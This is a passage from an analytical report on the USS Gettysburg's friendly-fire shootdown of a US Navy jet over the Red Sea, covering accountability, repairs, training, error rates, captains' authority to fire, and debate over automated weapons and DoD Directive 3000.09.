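A permission rule would have had a better chance of stopping the second missile. At least one person on the staff had seen friendly tracks where the missile had been. A new request for permission would have made an officer look at the second contact just as the first was turning out to be American. The officer could have withheld permission if in doubt, without being certain that the contact was friendly.

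This assumes that Hodges would have made a separate request for each target. If he approved both targets together, which the published extracts don't rule out, he might also have asked for permission to fire at both. The staff would then have had to withdraw permission after the first launch, which is much like using the veto they already had.

The second jet was several miles behind the first, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. An SM-2 averaging 900 metres per second takes about 20 seconds to cover 18 km, so a hold fire order might still have helped shortly after launch. Together with the 92 seconds between the shots, that would have given the staff nearly two minutes to save the second jet under the rules they already had.

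The most useful part of a request for permission to fire would have been asking which aircraft were still in the air. Gettysburg's watch could have asked the carrier directly without giving up any authority to fire. The Navy has not published whether anyone asked.

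## Who answered for the shootdown and what was changed

Captain Justin Hodges handed over command of Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, 39 days after the shootdown, while the investigation was still under way. According to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), Captain John Lucas "relieved" him. The Navy uses that word for every routine handover, but it sounds like a dismissal, and journalists later repeated it without explanation. The announcement quoted Hodges's thanks to his crew and did not mention the shootdown.

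Navy officials told Military.com that he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident*, 2025). He had commanded the ship since February 2023, so a scheduled departure is plausible, although a ceremony at sea is uncommon. Officials could not immediately say where he was going next or whether he had received an end-of-tour award, which the Navy traditionally gives in all but the worst cases.

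The Navy treated the captain of the carrier Truman differently. On 12 February 2025 the carrier collided with a merchant ship near Port Said without injuring anyone. The Navy publicly dismissed the captain about a week later, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command, as U.S. Fleet Forces Command confirmed. It did not wait for the investigation report, which came out in December. Hodges, whose ship had destroyed an American jet, left with a routine announcement, although he was already due to leave and a collision may be easier to judge quickly than a decision made during a missile attack.

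Hodges's departure is therefore poor evidence that the Navy punished him, though the Navy could have disciplined him later without announcing it.

### Names and penalties withheld

Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, told a naval symposium in January 2025 that the service had started three inquiries. Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025) describes them as an investigation of the incident and a review of the strike group's forces, both led by admirals, and a study of safety lessons by the Naval Safety Center. Kilby declined to discuss what the strike group's commander had done immediately after the incident, because officers were still gathering facts. He acknowledged that this would leave many in the audience dissatisfied, and the admirals on the panel took no questions.

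Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. He recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their practices, according to Marine Corps Times. Censors removed Hodges's name, the names of others responsible, any penalties, and many of the conclusions from the version made public in December 2025.

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" and that commanders at every level up to the officer's own had found them appropriate. The War Zone reported that the officer added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

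American law allows the Navy to withhold some of this material. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *FOIA Records* lists nine exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, including those for personal privacy, classified information and privileged internal deliberations, and states a policy of "maximum allowable disclosure". The senior officer did not rely on any of these exemptions in the quoted answer.

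The Navy has disclosed more in other cases. In 2024 it cited the Privacy Act when reporters asked about sailors who had run an illicit Wi-Fi network on a warship. According to *Navy Confirms Just One More Chief, Officer Punished for Illicit Wi-Fi Network on Warship* (2024), a spokeswoman still said 18 chiefs and one officer had gone to captain's mast, a disciplinary hearing held by a commanding officer. She said one chief had received a letter of instruction and the officer a non-punitive letter of concern.

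When a jet in Truman's hangar rolled overboard in April 2025, an unnamed sailor in the cockpit was responsible for the brakes. Investigators recommended withdrawing that sailor's qualifications, according to AP's account of the other Truman reports, but it is not publicly known whether the Navy punished the captain of Gettysburg.

### The argument over confidential discipline

There are good reasons to keep some discipline confidential. Investigators needed watchstanders to describe faults and mistakes candidly, and sailors who expect to be named in the press have a reason to say less. The junior members of the watch had not chosen their training schedule or written the software. Publicity might also make other captains hesitate, and a captain with nine seconds to stop a ballistic missile should not be worrying about their career.

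Secrecy does not remove that worry, however, because other captains can read that Hodges's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" but have to guess what consequences he faced.

Details of the incident appeared on social media months before the report. Investigators said this was because the jets' "aircrew was upset that no action was being taken" to prevent another such incident and saw a lack of accountability. The squadron that lost the jet was still flying from Truman in May 2025, so it mattered to its crews whether the cruiser could now recognise them.

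The aircrews may have been wrong about the lack of action. By mid-January, the Navy's top aviation officer was describing "a big debrief" to establish what had happened. But if the aircrews did not know what the Navy was doing, confidentiality had contributed to their complaint. After the leak, the Navy no longer controlled what the public learned.

Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who captained the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to see the Navy's investigations. He wanted them to learn the root causes of all three jet losses on Truman's deployment and who had been held accountable. He also wanted to know whether the Navy had spent too little on maintenance, training and leadership. He said a carrier normally loses no more than one aircraft on a deployment.

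Lippold's case is strongest on the causes of the shootdown. Congress pays for the oilers and exercises that the Truman group lacked, and to judge those budgets it needs the report's conclusions, which were removed, but not the name of a console operator. The penalties also matter because they would show whether the Navy punished only people aboard the cruiser or also the staff who did not intervene.

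For most of those involved, the Navy could publish the job, the finding and the type of penalty without a name, much as it did in the Wi-Fi case. Omitting the name would not hide the identity of a captain or an admiral, because only one person held each job that night. But the Navy had already named Hodges as captain and air defence commander, so leaving his name out of the report kept little private except the outcome of any disciplinary action. The dismissal of Truman's captain shows that the Navy does not treat every decision about a commanding officer as private.

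### Wikoff's endorsement

Vice Admiral George Wikoff endorsed the investigation in writing, although he had been the fleet commander responsible for the Truman group when Gettysburg fired. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a questioning attitude.

Wikoff named two parts of that risk, the condition of the equipment and the group's proficiency. Each weakness may have looked tolerable on its own, because a crew can work around an unreliable IFF system if it knows the other ships and aircraft well, and an inexperienced group can rely more on equipment that works. The Truman group had both problems when it began its strikes. Wikoff was senior enough to postpone the strikes or ask for another ship to run air defence, which no watchstander could do.

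It is less clear how much he knew. Sailors had not properly reported the IFF failures, so he may never have seen some of the evidence. This does not excuse him entirely, because a fleet commander can ask about a cruiser's equipment before relying on it. Even without a report from the watch, he could also have known that Gettysburg had spent most of the previous weeks away from the carrier.

The admission is credible because it was against his own interest, but it is weaker as a form of accountability. Although Hakimzadeh came from outside the group, Wikoff, who endorsed his findings, had a stake in them. The senior officer said that other commanders had also checked the accountability actions. Outsiders cannot tell whether those commanders examined Wikoff's part in the events as closely as Hodges's. When the report came out, Wikoff was commanding American naval forces in Europe and Africa.

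Denmark was much more open about a senior officer's failure when it dismissed its chief of defence over the Iver Huitfeldt affair. The Danish public learned which warnings he had received and not passed on. In Wikoff's case, the public knows that he misjudged the risk, but not which warnings he had seen.

### Repairs to Aegis

The senior officer said that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. That is slightly less than the value of the destroyed jet. The published remarks do not break this sum down into IFF and other faults, so it is unclear whether the money also went toward fixing the faulty Link 16 position reports.

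The IFF repair addresses the most direct failure in identification. It should help the ship receive an aircraft's reply, display it while it is current and attach it to the right track. The Navy had found the interoperability fault across the fleet, so repairing Gettysburg alone would have left other crews with the same weakness. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting.

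A second officer at the briefing, from the surface fleet, said the Navy was "on a path to burn down that technical debt", meaning a backlog of known software defects. This implies that the work was unfinished a year after the shootdown. Even fixing every defect would not help a ship identify an aircraft whose transponder is off, as the Reaper's was when Hessen fired at it.

The senior officer also praised contractors for correcting Aegis software rapidly over the previous two years. If that is accurate, the Navy could already get faults fixed quickly before Gettysburg fired, but contractors needed a report clear enough to find the fault, and the cruiser's crew had not provided one.

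### Training the watch

The surface officer said the Navy had begun 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center in San Diego. The officer's published remarks do not list the initiatives, which appear to address the watchstanders' poor proficiency and perhaps their failure to speak up. At the January 2025 symposium, the heads of the surface and aviation forces had also called for their communities to train together more effectively, which would address Gettysburg's unfamiliarity with the carrier's aircraft.

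The centre's later work gives some idea of the Navy's direction, although its announcements do not describe it as a response to the shootdown. In January 2026, the centre brought together 207 tactics instructors and representatives of 87 commands for a week to turn lessons from the fleet into updated tactics, the U.S. Navy reported. These instructors advise ships' crews and train their watches.

In August the centre's current and former commanders discussed a newer programme, the Surface Warfare Combat Training Continuum. The programme is meant to set standards for tactical watchstanders and record how well individuals, teams and ships perform, according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *SMWDC Hosts Former Commanders, including Vice Chief of Naval Operations for Annual Huddle* (2026). The centre expected to graduate about 145 tactics instructors in 2026, compared with 84 in 2015.

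Such records could help a fleet commander make the assessment that Wikoff said he had failed to make. The Truman group's watchstanders were certified but performed badly in combat, and a certificate does not show whether a team passed easily or only just. Performance records would be more useful if the exercises included the conditions Gettysburg's crew faced, with friendly jets returning during an attack and IFF working only intermittently. Crews also change so often that old results may be a poor guide to how the people now on watch would perform.

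Training does not solve the Navy's staff shortages. A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense in December 2025 that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, but said that fleet commanders only certify a ship to deploy if it has the people, training and equipment for its mission. John Cordle, a retired Navy captain, was sceptical about reforms that followed earlier accidents. SLDinfo's *Charting a Course for A Way Ahead for the U.S. Navy* summarises his warning that hiring freezes had left the surface fleet without human factors specialists, who study how fatigue, workload and equipment design affect performance. Those vacancies are relevant to the shootdown because some of Gettysburg's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

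Gettysburg has deployed again under Lucas. It returned to Norfolk in March 2026 after five months of countering drug trafficking groups and enforcing sanctions in the Western Hemisphere, according to Seapower's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions* (2026). The deployment was a poor test of the changes because those missions demand much less of a cruiser's air defence watch than the Red Sea did.

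### The Office of Warfighting Advantage

The official who spoke to Breaking Defense also pointed to a new organisation, the Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose task is to incorporate lessons from accidents into future training. The official could not promise "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong. The office's *About OWA* describes a wider job that includes teaching people to solve problems and measuring performance across the Navy.

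In May 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, described the Tiered Learning System that the office leads in the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #8* (2026). Each command tries to find and fix its own problems and sends those it cannot solve to a higher level. Improvement offices in the larger commands track the corrections. Caudle wanted to cut the time between noticing a problem and correcting it across the fleet from months to days. He acknowledged that the Navy had been better at documenting lessons than at making them last.

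This system addresses the gap between Gettysburg's sailors, who knew that IFF was failing, and the senior officers who could have acted. Caudle said the Navy would measure success partly by how quickly it corrected faults and whether they recurred. He also wanted more near misses to be reported, so a rise in reports could be a sign of progress. The system can work only if crews believe that reporting an unreliable sensor will bring help and not simply count against the ship.

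| Change | Safeguard it addresses | Published progress |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis software repairs | Display of IFF replies and matching of replies to tracks | More than $55 million spent by December 2025; work continuing |
| 15 training initiatives | Watchstanders' proficiency and probably forceful backup | Announced as under way in December 2025 |
| Surface Warfare Combat Training Continuum | Evidence that a watch can do its job | Commanders discussed the programme in August 2026 |
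| Office of Warfighting Advantage | Reporting of faults and assessment of risk | Tiered Learning System being introduced in May 2026 |

The table has no separate row for the staff's veto. Better software would not have made the battle watch captain use that veto. More practice with the cruiser might help, if the training initiatives include the admirals' staffs as well as the ships.

### Captains' authority to fire

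The public record of the Navy's response shows no change in captains' authority to fire. The measures officials described in December 2025 concerned software, training and learning from accidents. None required a captain to ask permission before firing at an incoming missile, or to get an admiral's approval for a second shot.

Caudle wrote in his message that the Navy could trust a faster-learning force with more "delegated autonomy" when communications are poor. He summarised the idea as "autonomy pushed down, visibility pushed up, accountability throughout". This is a general principle for the fleet and does not set rules for firing at aircraft.

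Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the surface forces, also called for speed in January 2026, when he told the Surface Navy Association that the Navy must "process, decide, and adapt faster than any competitor" (Jones, 2026, *SWOBOSS delivers Status of the Force at the 2026 Surface Navy Association National Symposium*). Faster processing could have helped Gettysburg's watch if it had brought the jets' identity to the captain sooner, but a faster decision based on the wrong label would have left even less time to correct the label.

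The Navy could have changed some officers' authority in secret, such as what an air defence commander may order other ships to do, but not a captain's right to defend the ship.

After another American aircraft was lost, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after an encounter with a second American aircraft, and its pilot ejected. Military officials did not identify the second aircraft or say whether it had fired. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced the new term two days after the loss, according to Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*.

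## What the record shows about delegated and automatic fire

American captains had the authority to fire throughout the Red Sea campaign, and the Houthis never hit one of their ships. Those ships also fired two missiles at American jets. Admirals, analysts and lawyers have drawn different lessons, some about who should decide to fire and others about how much of the decision to leave to a machine. The published figures do not all count the same things, which affects how strongly they support each lesson.

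### The campaign in figures

In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the Houthis had attacked American warships 170 times and merchant ships 140 times in 15 months, according to Defense One. In March, the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) put the totals at 174 and 145. No later official total appears to be public, although Navy CRF's *USS Harry S. Truman returns to US after months of battling Houthis* says the Truman group was "under constant fire" during the bombing campaign that followed.

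Officials did not define an attack, which could presumably mean a single drone or the 17 weapons that the Houthis fired at Stockdale and Spruance in November 2024. A defence official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Houthi attacks on commercial vessels continue unimpeded* in June 2024 said the Houthis had "attacked or threatened" naval and merchant ships 190 times. The United States Institute of Peace's *Houthi Explainer* gives the Pentagon's figure for about the same period as more than 190 attacks, without mentioning threats. It adds that researchers at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy recorded attacks on 80 merchant ships, and that the Houthis claimed more attacks than anyone could verify.

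In *Status of the Force Address*, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane (2025) counted 26 American ships involved by January 2025. A year later, in *Status of the Force*, he raised the total to 35 and said that every ship had come home and "not a single Sailor was hurt". He must have meant the ships' crews, because one of the two men who ejected near Gettysburg had minor injuries.

McLane also disclosed how much ammunition the surface fleet used in the first 15 months, as The War Zone reported in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea*. Responsible Statecraft extended the missile count to June 2025. Its estimates for the SM-2 and SM-6 are exactly 1.4 times the Navy's figures, which is also the ratio of 21 months to 15. Responsible Statecraft therefore seems to have assumed that ships kept firing at the same rate, although a ceasefire and then a truce stopped most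 attacks on American ships for much of the additional six months.

| | First 15 months | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on American warships | 170 | 174 by March 2025 |
| Attacks on merchant ships | 140 | 145 by March 2025 |
| American surface ships involved | 26 | 35 by the end |
| Drones that American forces shot down | 480 | No later total |
| SM-2 missiles fired | 120 | About 168 by June 2025 (estimate) |
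| SM-6 missiles fired | 80 | About 112 by June 2025 (estimate) |
| Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles fired | 20 together | 17 SM-3s by June 2025 (estimate); no figure for Sea Sparrows |
| Five-inch gun rounds fired | 160 | No later total |
| American warships hit | 0 | 0 |

Figures for individual ships and groups cannot simply be added up. Warrior Maven's *Navy USS Carney Conducted 51 Operational "Engagements" in the Red Sea* lists two strikes on Yemen and one Iranian ballistic missile separately from the 51 engagements. The total is 54, one short of the 55 that McLane later reported. He said Carney had fired 71 missiles, and Janes reported that the Eisenhower group fired 155 Standard Missiles on a deployment that ended in July 2024. These add up to 226, more than the 220 air defence missiles that the whole surface fleet fired in 15 months. Either the two counts overlap or Carney's includes missiles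 fired at land targets.

The Eisenhower group also reported 770 "total engagements", including non-kinetic ones such as jamming. The whole Navy counted a little over 400 drones and missiles engaged over a longer period. An engagement is therefore not the same as a shootdown, and an error rate per engagement would depend on which definition of "engagement" it used.

### Working out an error rate

Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at friendly aircraft. Measured against the 220 missiles that American ships had fired by January 2025, that is an error rate of 0.9 percent, but other reasonable ways of calculating the rate give very different results.

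| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 missiles fired at American jets | 220 air defence missiles | 0.9% |
| 2 missiles | 120 SM-2s | 1.7% |
| 2 missiles | About 297 Standard Missiles by June 2025 | 0.7% |
| 2 targets | About 111 targets | 1.8% |
| 1 incident | 35 ships | 2.9% |
| 1 incident | 4 carrier strike groups by January 2025 | 25% |
| 2 jets | 11,000 flights from Truman | 0.02% |

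The figure of 111 targets is based on McLane's remark that the fleet fired about two rounds at each incoming missile. Gettysburg fired one at each jet, which leaves 218 missiles for about 109 other targets. Counting targets suits a study of decisions better than counting missiles, because a captain who fires two missiles at one target has usually made one decision.

The shootdown total is a poor denominator for an error rate because it includes drones that pilots shot down without any ship's captain deciding to fire. Two errors against 480 drones would be 0.4 percent, but 220 missiles at two per target account for only about 110 targets of all kinds, so guns and aircraft must have brought down most of the drones. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that by mid-2024 the Navy had shifted to cheaper Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles, which aircraft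 carry.

Every rate based on weapons fired also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. Measuring how often captains mistake friends for enemies would require a count of the friendly aircraft that came within range. Truman's 11,000 flights are a rough substitute, and they give a rate of one mistaken shot per 5,500 flights. But that total covers the whole deployment, including flights far from the Red Sea and many on days when nobody was attacking.

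The risk was concentrated in a few hours when missiles and returning jets were in the air together. The Navy has not published how many American aircraft came within Gettysburg's range during the attack of 21 to 22 December. If we assume 20 for illustration, the ship fired on 10 percent of them. The calculation shows how a system can be extremely safe on average but dangerous during such an attack.

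The public also learns about only some mistakes. For example, it took almost a year for the public to learn that Gettysburg's crew had targeted a third aircraft. If both missiles had missed, outsiders might never have heard of the incident. Other crews may have targeted friendly aircraft and stopped in time, and those cases would be the best evidence of how well the checks worked.

Even a complete list of incidents would be short, and one friendly-fire incident cannot show whether American captains were unusually careful or lucky. Gettysburg's shots count as one incident here because they came 92 seconds apart and had largely the same causes. If campaigns like this one produced one such incident on average, chance alone would give none in 37 percent of them and two or more in 26 percent.

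### Wrongful shots and missed weapons

A captain can also fail by holding fire. The Houthis did not hit an American warship in 174 attacks, although the missile that Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed came within about a mile. If the attacks were independent, that record would be compatible, by a standard statistical rule, with a chance of a hit of up to about 1.7 percent per attack. However, the attacks were not independent, and some needed no defence because the weapon was going to miss.

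Merchant ships fared much worse. The Washington Examiner reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency counted more than 40 attempted attacks between November 2023 and March 2024, with 18 ships damaged and one hijacked. The Houthis sank Rubymar and Tutor in 2024, and Magic Seas and Eternity C in July 2025. The total number of ships hit during the campaign is less certain, because sources differ on whether to count near misses and slight damage.

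These losses are weak evidence about captains' judgement. Often no warship was close enough to intervene, and the American truce with the Houthis, in place by July 2025, did not cover foreign merchant ships. A merchant ship's loss counts as a failure to fire only if a warship had detected the weapon, could have reached it and had permission to defend the ship. The published totals do not count such cases separately.

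Two earlier disasters show how deadly it can be to hold fire against an attacker or to fire on a civilian aircraft. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed 290 people.

The difference in likely deaths can favour firing even when the contact is probably a friendly fighter. Suppose 37 people would die if the captain held fire against a real missile, and two would die if the captain fired at a friendly fighter. Firing then causes fewer deaths on average whenever the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 37), or about 5 percent. If the contact might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89 percent. The example assumes that every missile hits unless the captain fires, and ignores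 other weapons and the wider consequences of a mistake.

If the threshold for firing is as low as 5 percent, a captain with no time left may reasonably fire at a contact that is probably friendly. But the calculation leaves out the option of asking first. If 20 seconds remain and the carrier can identify the aircraft, asking may save a friendly jet and still leave time to fire at a hostile one.

### The case that delegation worked

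Among senior officers, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has come closest to arguing that combat has proved delegation right. In *On the Posture of the United States Navy* (Caudle, 2026), he told senators that "decision advantage matters more than perfect information" and that he wanted a force "trained and empowered" to carry out a commander's intent when communications fail. He drew these conclusions from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, not specifically from the Red Sea.

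In May 2024, Rear Admiral Fred Pyle told CSIS that systems and sailors in the Red Sea were "performing as designed, and as trained". He credited years of investment in Aegis, missiles and simulators that put watchstanders under stress. He did not discuss who held the authority to fire, and he spoke seven months before USS Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets.

An engagement two days after that incident supports Caudle's argument better than the totals do. At 3 a.m. on Christmas Eve 2024, a watch officer aboard the destroyer USS The Sullivans detected a ballistic missile leaving Yemen. The crew determined it was heading for Israel, and the tactical action officer (TAO) called the captain to the combat information center (CIC). In the 30 seconds before he arrived, the watch checked the ship's systems, prepared the weapons and confirmed its authority to fire. The captain made a final check and gave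 the order. McLane, who told the story in January 2026, said both tracks then vanished from the screens and the TAO received a report of a probable kill.

The crew needed permission to defend Israel and could hardly have obtained it from Washington in 30 seconds, so they were presumably confirming permission they already held. In this case, advance permission still allowed for checks, and the captain, not the TAO, made the decision.

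The record offers less evidence on whether delegation was the reason no warship was hit. Every American ship had the same right of self-defence, so there are no ships without it to compare them with. The missiles' reliability, the crews' training and the Houthis' poor aim could all have produced the same result. The main argument for delegation against ballistic missiles is that they leave only seconds to respond, which is true whether or not any missile ever gets through.

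Gettysburg is an awkward case for Caudle's principle. The captain, whose information was far from perfect, acted with initiative while the ship's communications and identification systems were unreliable, which is close to the situation Caudle described. But the principle works when the missing information would not change the decision, and one answer from the carrier's air controllers could have changed the captain's decision.

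### The case for more automation and AI

McLane drew a different lesson from the speed of the attacks, which was to use AI to respond faster. In his 2026 speech, he described a Warfighting Data Ecosystem that applies AI across sensors and weapons to "compress the kill chain", meaning to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Cooper's praise for Maven is consistent with this view.

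Neither officer argued that AI should decide to fire. McLane said that the "decisive factor" aboard The Sullivans was human, and pointed to a crew that had rehearsed thousands of times. Arguing for faster processing is therefore compatible with leaving the order to fire to a captain, and evidence for decision aids should be kept separate from evidence for automatic fire.

A decision aid could have helped Gettysburg's watch, because computers combine information faster and better than tired people do. It could have compared each label with the track's height and speed, and warned that a supposed sea-skimming missile was flying thousands of metres up. It could also have checked whether the contact had come from the carrier's aircraft or was flying an approach to the deck.

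The benefit would have depended on the inputs. A program that took the missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply as evidence of an enemy would have repeated the crew's mistake. A better program would have accounted for how often IFF had failed that day and given the missing reply less weight. Faster software delivery might also have helped. McLane wanted to field improvements "in hours, not years", and an early correction to the IFF software would have removed one cause of the shootdown before Truman launched its first strikes.

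The Red Sea offers less support for automatic fire. Crews apparently ordered most launches themselves, and no weapon hit a warship, so automatic fire could not have improved on that result. The case for it rests on larger attacks than the Houthis managed, in which a captain would face many more decisions at once than the captains of Stockdale and Spruance did. Narrow rules allowing automatic fire at fast, low objects could relieve the captain of those decisions.

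In the Gettysburg incident, the firing criteria mattered as much as whether a person or a computer applied them, and the incident does not show that a machine would have done worse. An automatic system that accepted the crew's "cruise missile" label would have fired on the jets. If it had also required a height below 100 metres, it would not have fired on the tanker, going by its pilot's account of his altitude.

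### What human approval added

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that oversight by a person "on the loop", who watches a system and can stop it, "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It said supervision becomes "rubber-stamping" because people trust machines too readily, have too little time, and cannot think as fast as machines work.

Excessive trust in machines fits the Gettysburg case well, since Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators criticised the crew for it. Whether the captain was right to give approval depended on whether the label he approved was correct.

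Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because people had 92 seconds between the launches and did not use the evidence that contradicted the label. Human approval failed in this case, but that does not prove it must fail whenever a display is wrong. Human control also saved the third aircraft.

On the public evidence, the captain ordered the launches, so he was also not "on the loop" in the organisation's sense, which means supervising an automatic system as it chooses and fires. The incident suggests that the problem is wider than the organisation claimed, since a person who gives the order can rely on a wrong picture just as a supervisor can. The launches would have met a rule that required only a human order.

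Human approval is most useful when the person has a source of information that the machine lacks, such as the carrier's air controllers.

### The case that training and equipment were at fault

The U.S. Navy blamed training, backup and cohesion in its own account, which leaves out delegation. When the reports came out, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, said they reinforced the need to keep "investing in our people", according to Janes. He was commenting on all four Truman investigations, including one into a collision in which nobody fired a weapon. Air Force Times summarised the causes of the shootdown as "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment".

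Comparing the ships supports this explanation. By January 2025, 26 American ships had operated under the same basic authority to fire, and many had the same IFF weakness, but only Gettysburg is known to have fired on American aircraft. Authority alone therefore cannot explain the mistake. Gettysburg differed from the other ships in how little its crew knew about the strike group and its plans.

Poor training and a faulty display produced a wrong belief, but the command system can still explain why the mistake went so far. The captain had the authority to act on that belief without anyone else agreeing. The staff's silence for almost five minutes mattered because the system relied on them to object and did not require their consent.

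The Navy also has an interest in attributing the failure to training and software, because fixing them leaves its command structure intact. It both investigated the failure and chose the remedies. The finding may still be right, and the redacted evidence supports much of it, but almost any human error can be attributed to poor training after the event. The explanation would be stronger if the Navy showed that crews with better exercise results made fewer identification errors when IFF failed intermittently.

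Of the four arguments, this one best explains why Gettysburg differed from other ships, while the case for delegation is strongest when a missile leaves only seconds to respond. The two are compatible, because a navy can need captains to decide alone against ballistic missiles and still be at fault for sending a captain into combat with a poor tactical picture and an unprepared watch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

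American policy on weapons that choose their own targets specifically addresses warships under attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous system is "operator-supervised" if an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

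An operator may select a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of target. An Aegis rule to fire on every fast, low track without a friendly reply covers a class, so an operator who switches it on has not selected the targets.

| Setting | Category under the directive (inferred from its definitions) |
|---|---|
| Aegis settings in which a person orders each launch | Semi-autonomous |
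| Aegis, Auto-Special | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Phalanx, manual | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx, automatic | Operator-supervised autonomous |

A Pentagon directive requires three of the department's most senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before the military fields them. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time for individual decisions or involve too many weapons at once.

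The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Missiles and drones clearly qualify. A crewed aircraft is harder to classify because it is equipment with people inside. The exemption also covers networked defence, so it can apply to a cruiser protecting a carrier. The previous version, from 2012, mentioned only onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vessels.

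Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's other standards, which also apply to semi-autonomous systems. Systems must undergo realistic testing, and the services must watch for changes in a system or its surroundings that require more testing. Operators must have displays they can readily understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and "transparent feedback on system status".

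That last requirement is highly relevant to Gettysburg, where sailors who took over the watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The directive leaves unclear whether IFF counts as part of the weapon system, but its stated aim is to let operators make informed decisions about targets. A display that showed a missing reply without showing that the receiver was unreliable would not have served that aim.

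The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It requires the services to reduce this risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify which officer must decide. A captain, a TAO or an admiral could exercise that judgment, so the directive would permit the delegation that the Navy used in the Red Sea.

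The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive had last been revised in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

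CSIS proposed treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The software that matches IFF replies to tracks could then get the same scrutiny as the missile. That scrutiny would have helped Gettysburg more than a stricter rule for automatic launch, since the missiles and launchers worked as the crew commanded.

### International talks and research on human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on a definition. In 2025, an expert group there worked on a draft that described a weapon able to select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States also held consultations in New York that May at the General Assembly's request. The Geneva group works by consensus, so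 one government can block an agreement. Its mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

Under the 2025 wording, Phalanx in automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon. That would not necessarily make it unlawful, because its targets are mostly objects, it operates in a limited area and an operator can switch it off, all of which supporters of regulation often ask for. These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it. In 1991, rounds from USS Jarrett's automatic gun hit USS Missouri.

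The draft set out general rules and did not analyse any particular engagement. Its definition would exclude the campaign's best-documented error, Gettysburg's destruction of the F/A-18 with a missile, because a person ordered the ship to fire. A treaty using that definition could still regulate the gun that may have saved Gravely.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights. Air defence in the Red Sea shows why the difference matters. Crews need separate training for each type of system, because the person overseeing an operator-supervised gun must be able to stop it within seconds, while the person operating a semi-autonomous missile system must be able to tell whether the recommended target is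 the right one.

*Losing the Loop*, by Annett and Giordano, describes a spectrum of AI systems in the American military. At the lowest level, AI combines data, finds patterns and makes recommendations, while human judgement remains "active, visible, and attributable". In the Gettysburg case, investigators could attribute the decision to the captain, but they had more trouble determining whether his judgement was active, because he had accepted a picture that his watch had not checked.

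Researchers cannot yet use the campaign to measure how well supervision of automatic fire works, because the Navy has not published which engagements were automatic. They would also need to know in which cases an operator stopped a launch, and how long each operator had to decide. The ships' recordings probably contain much of this information.
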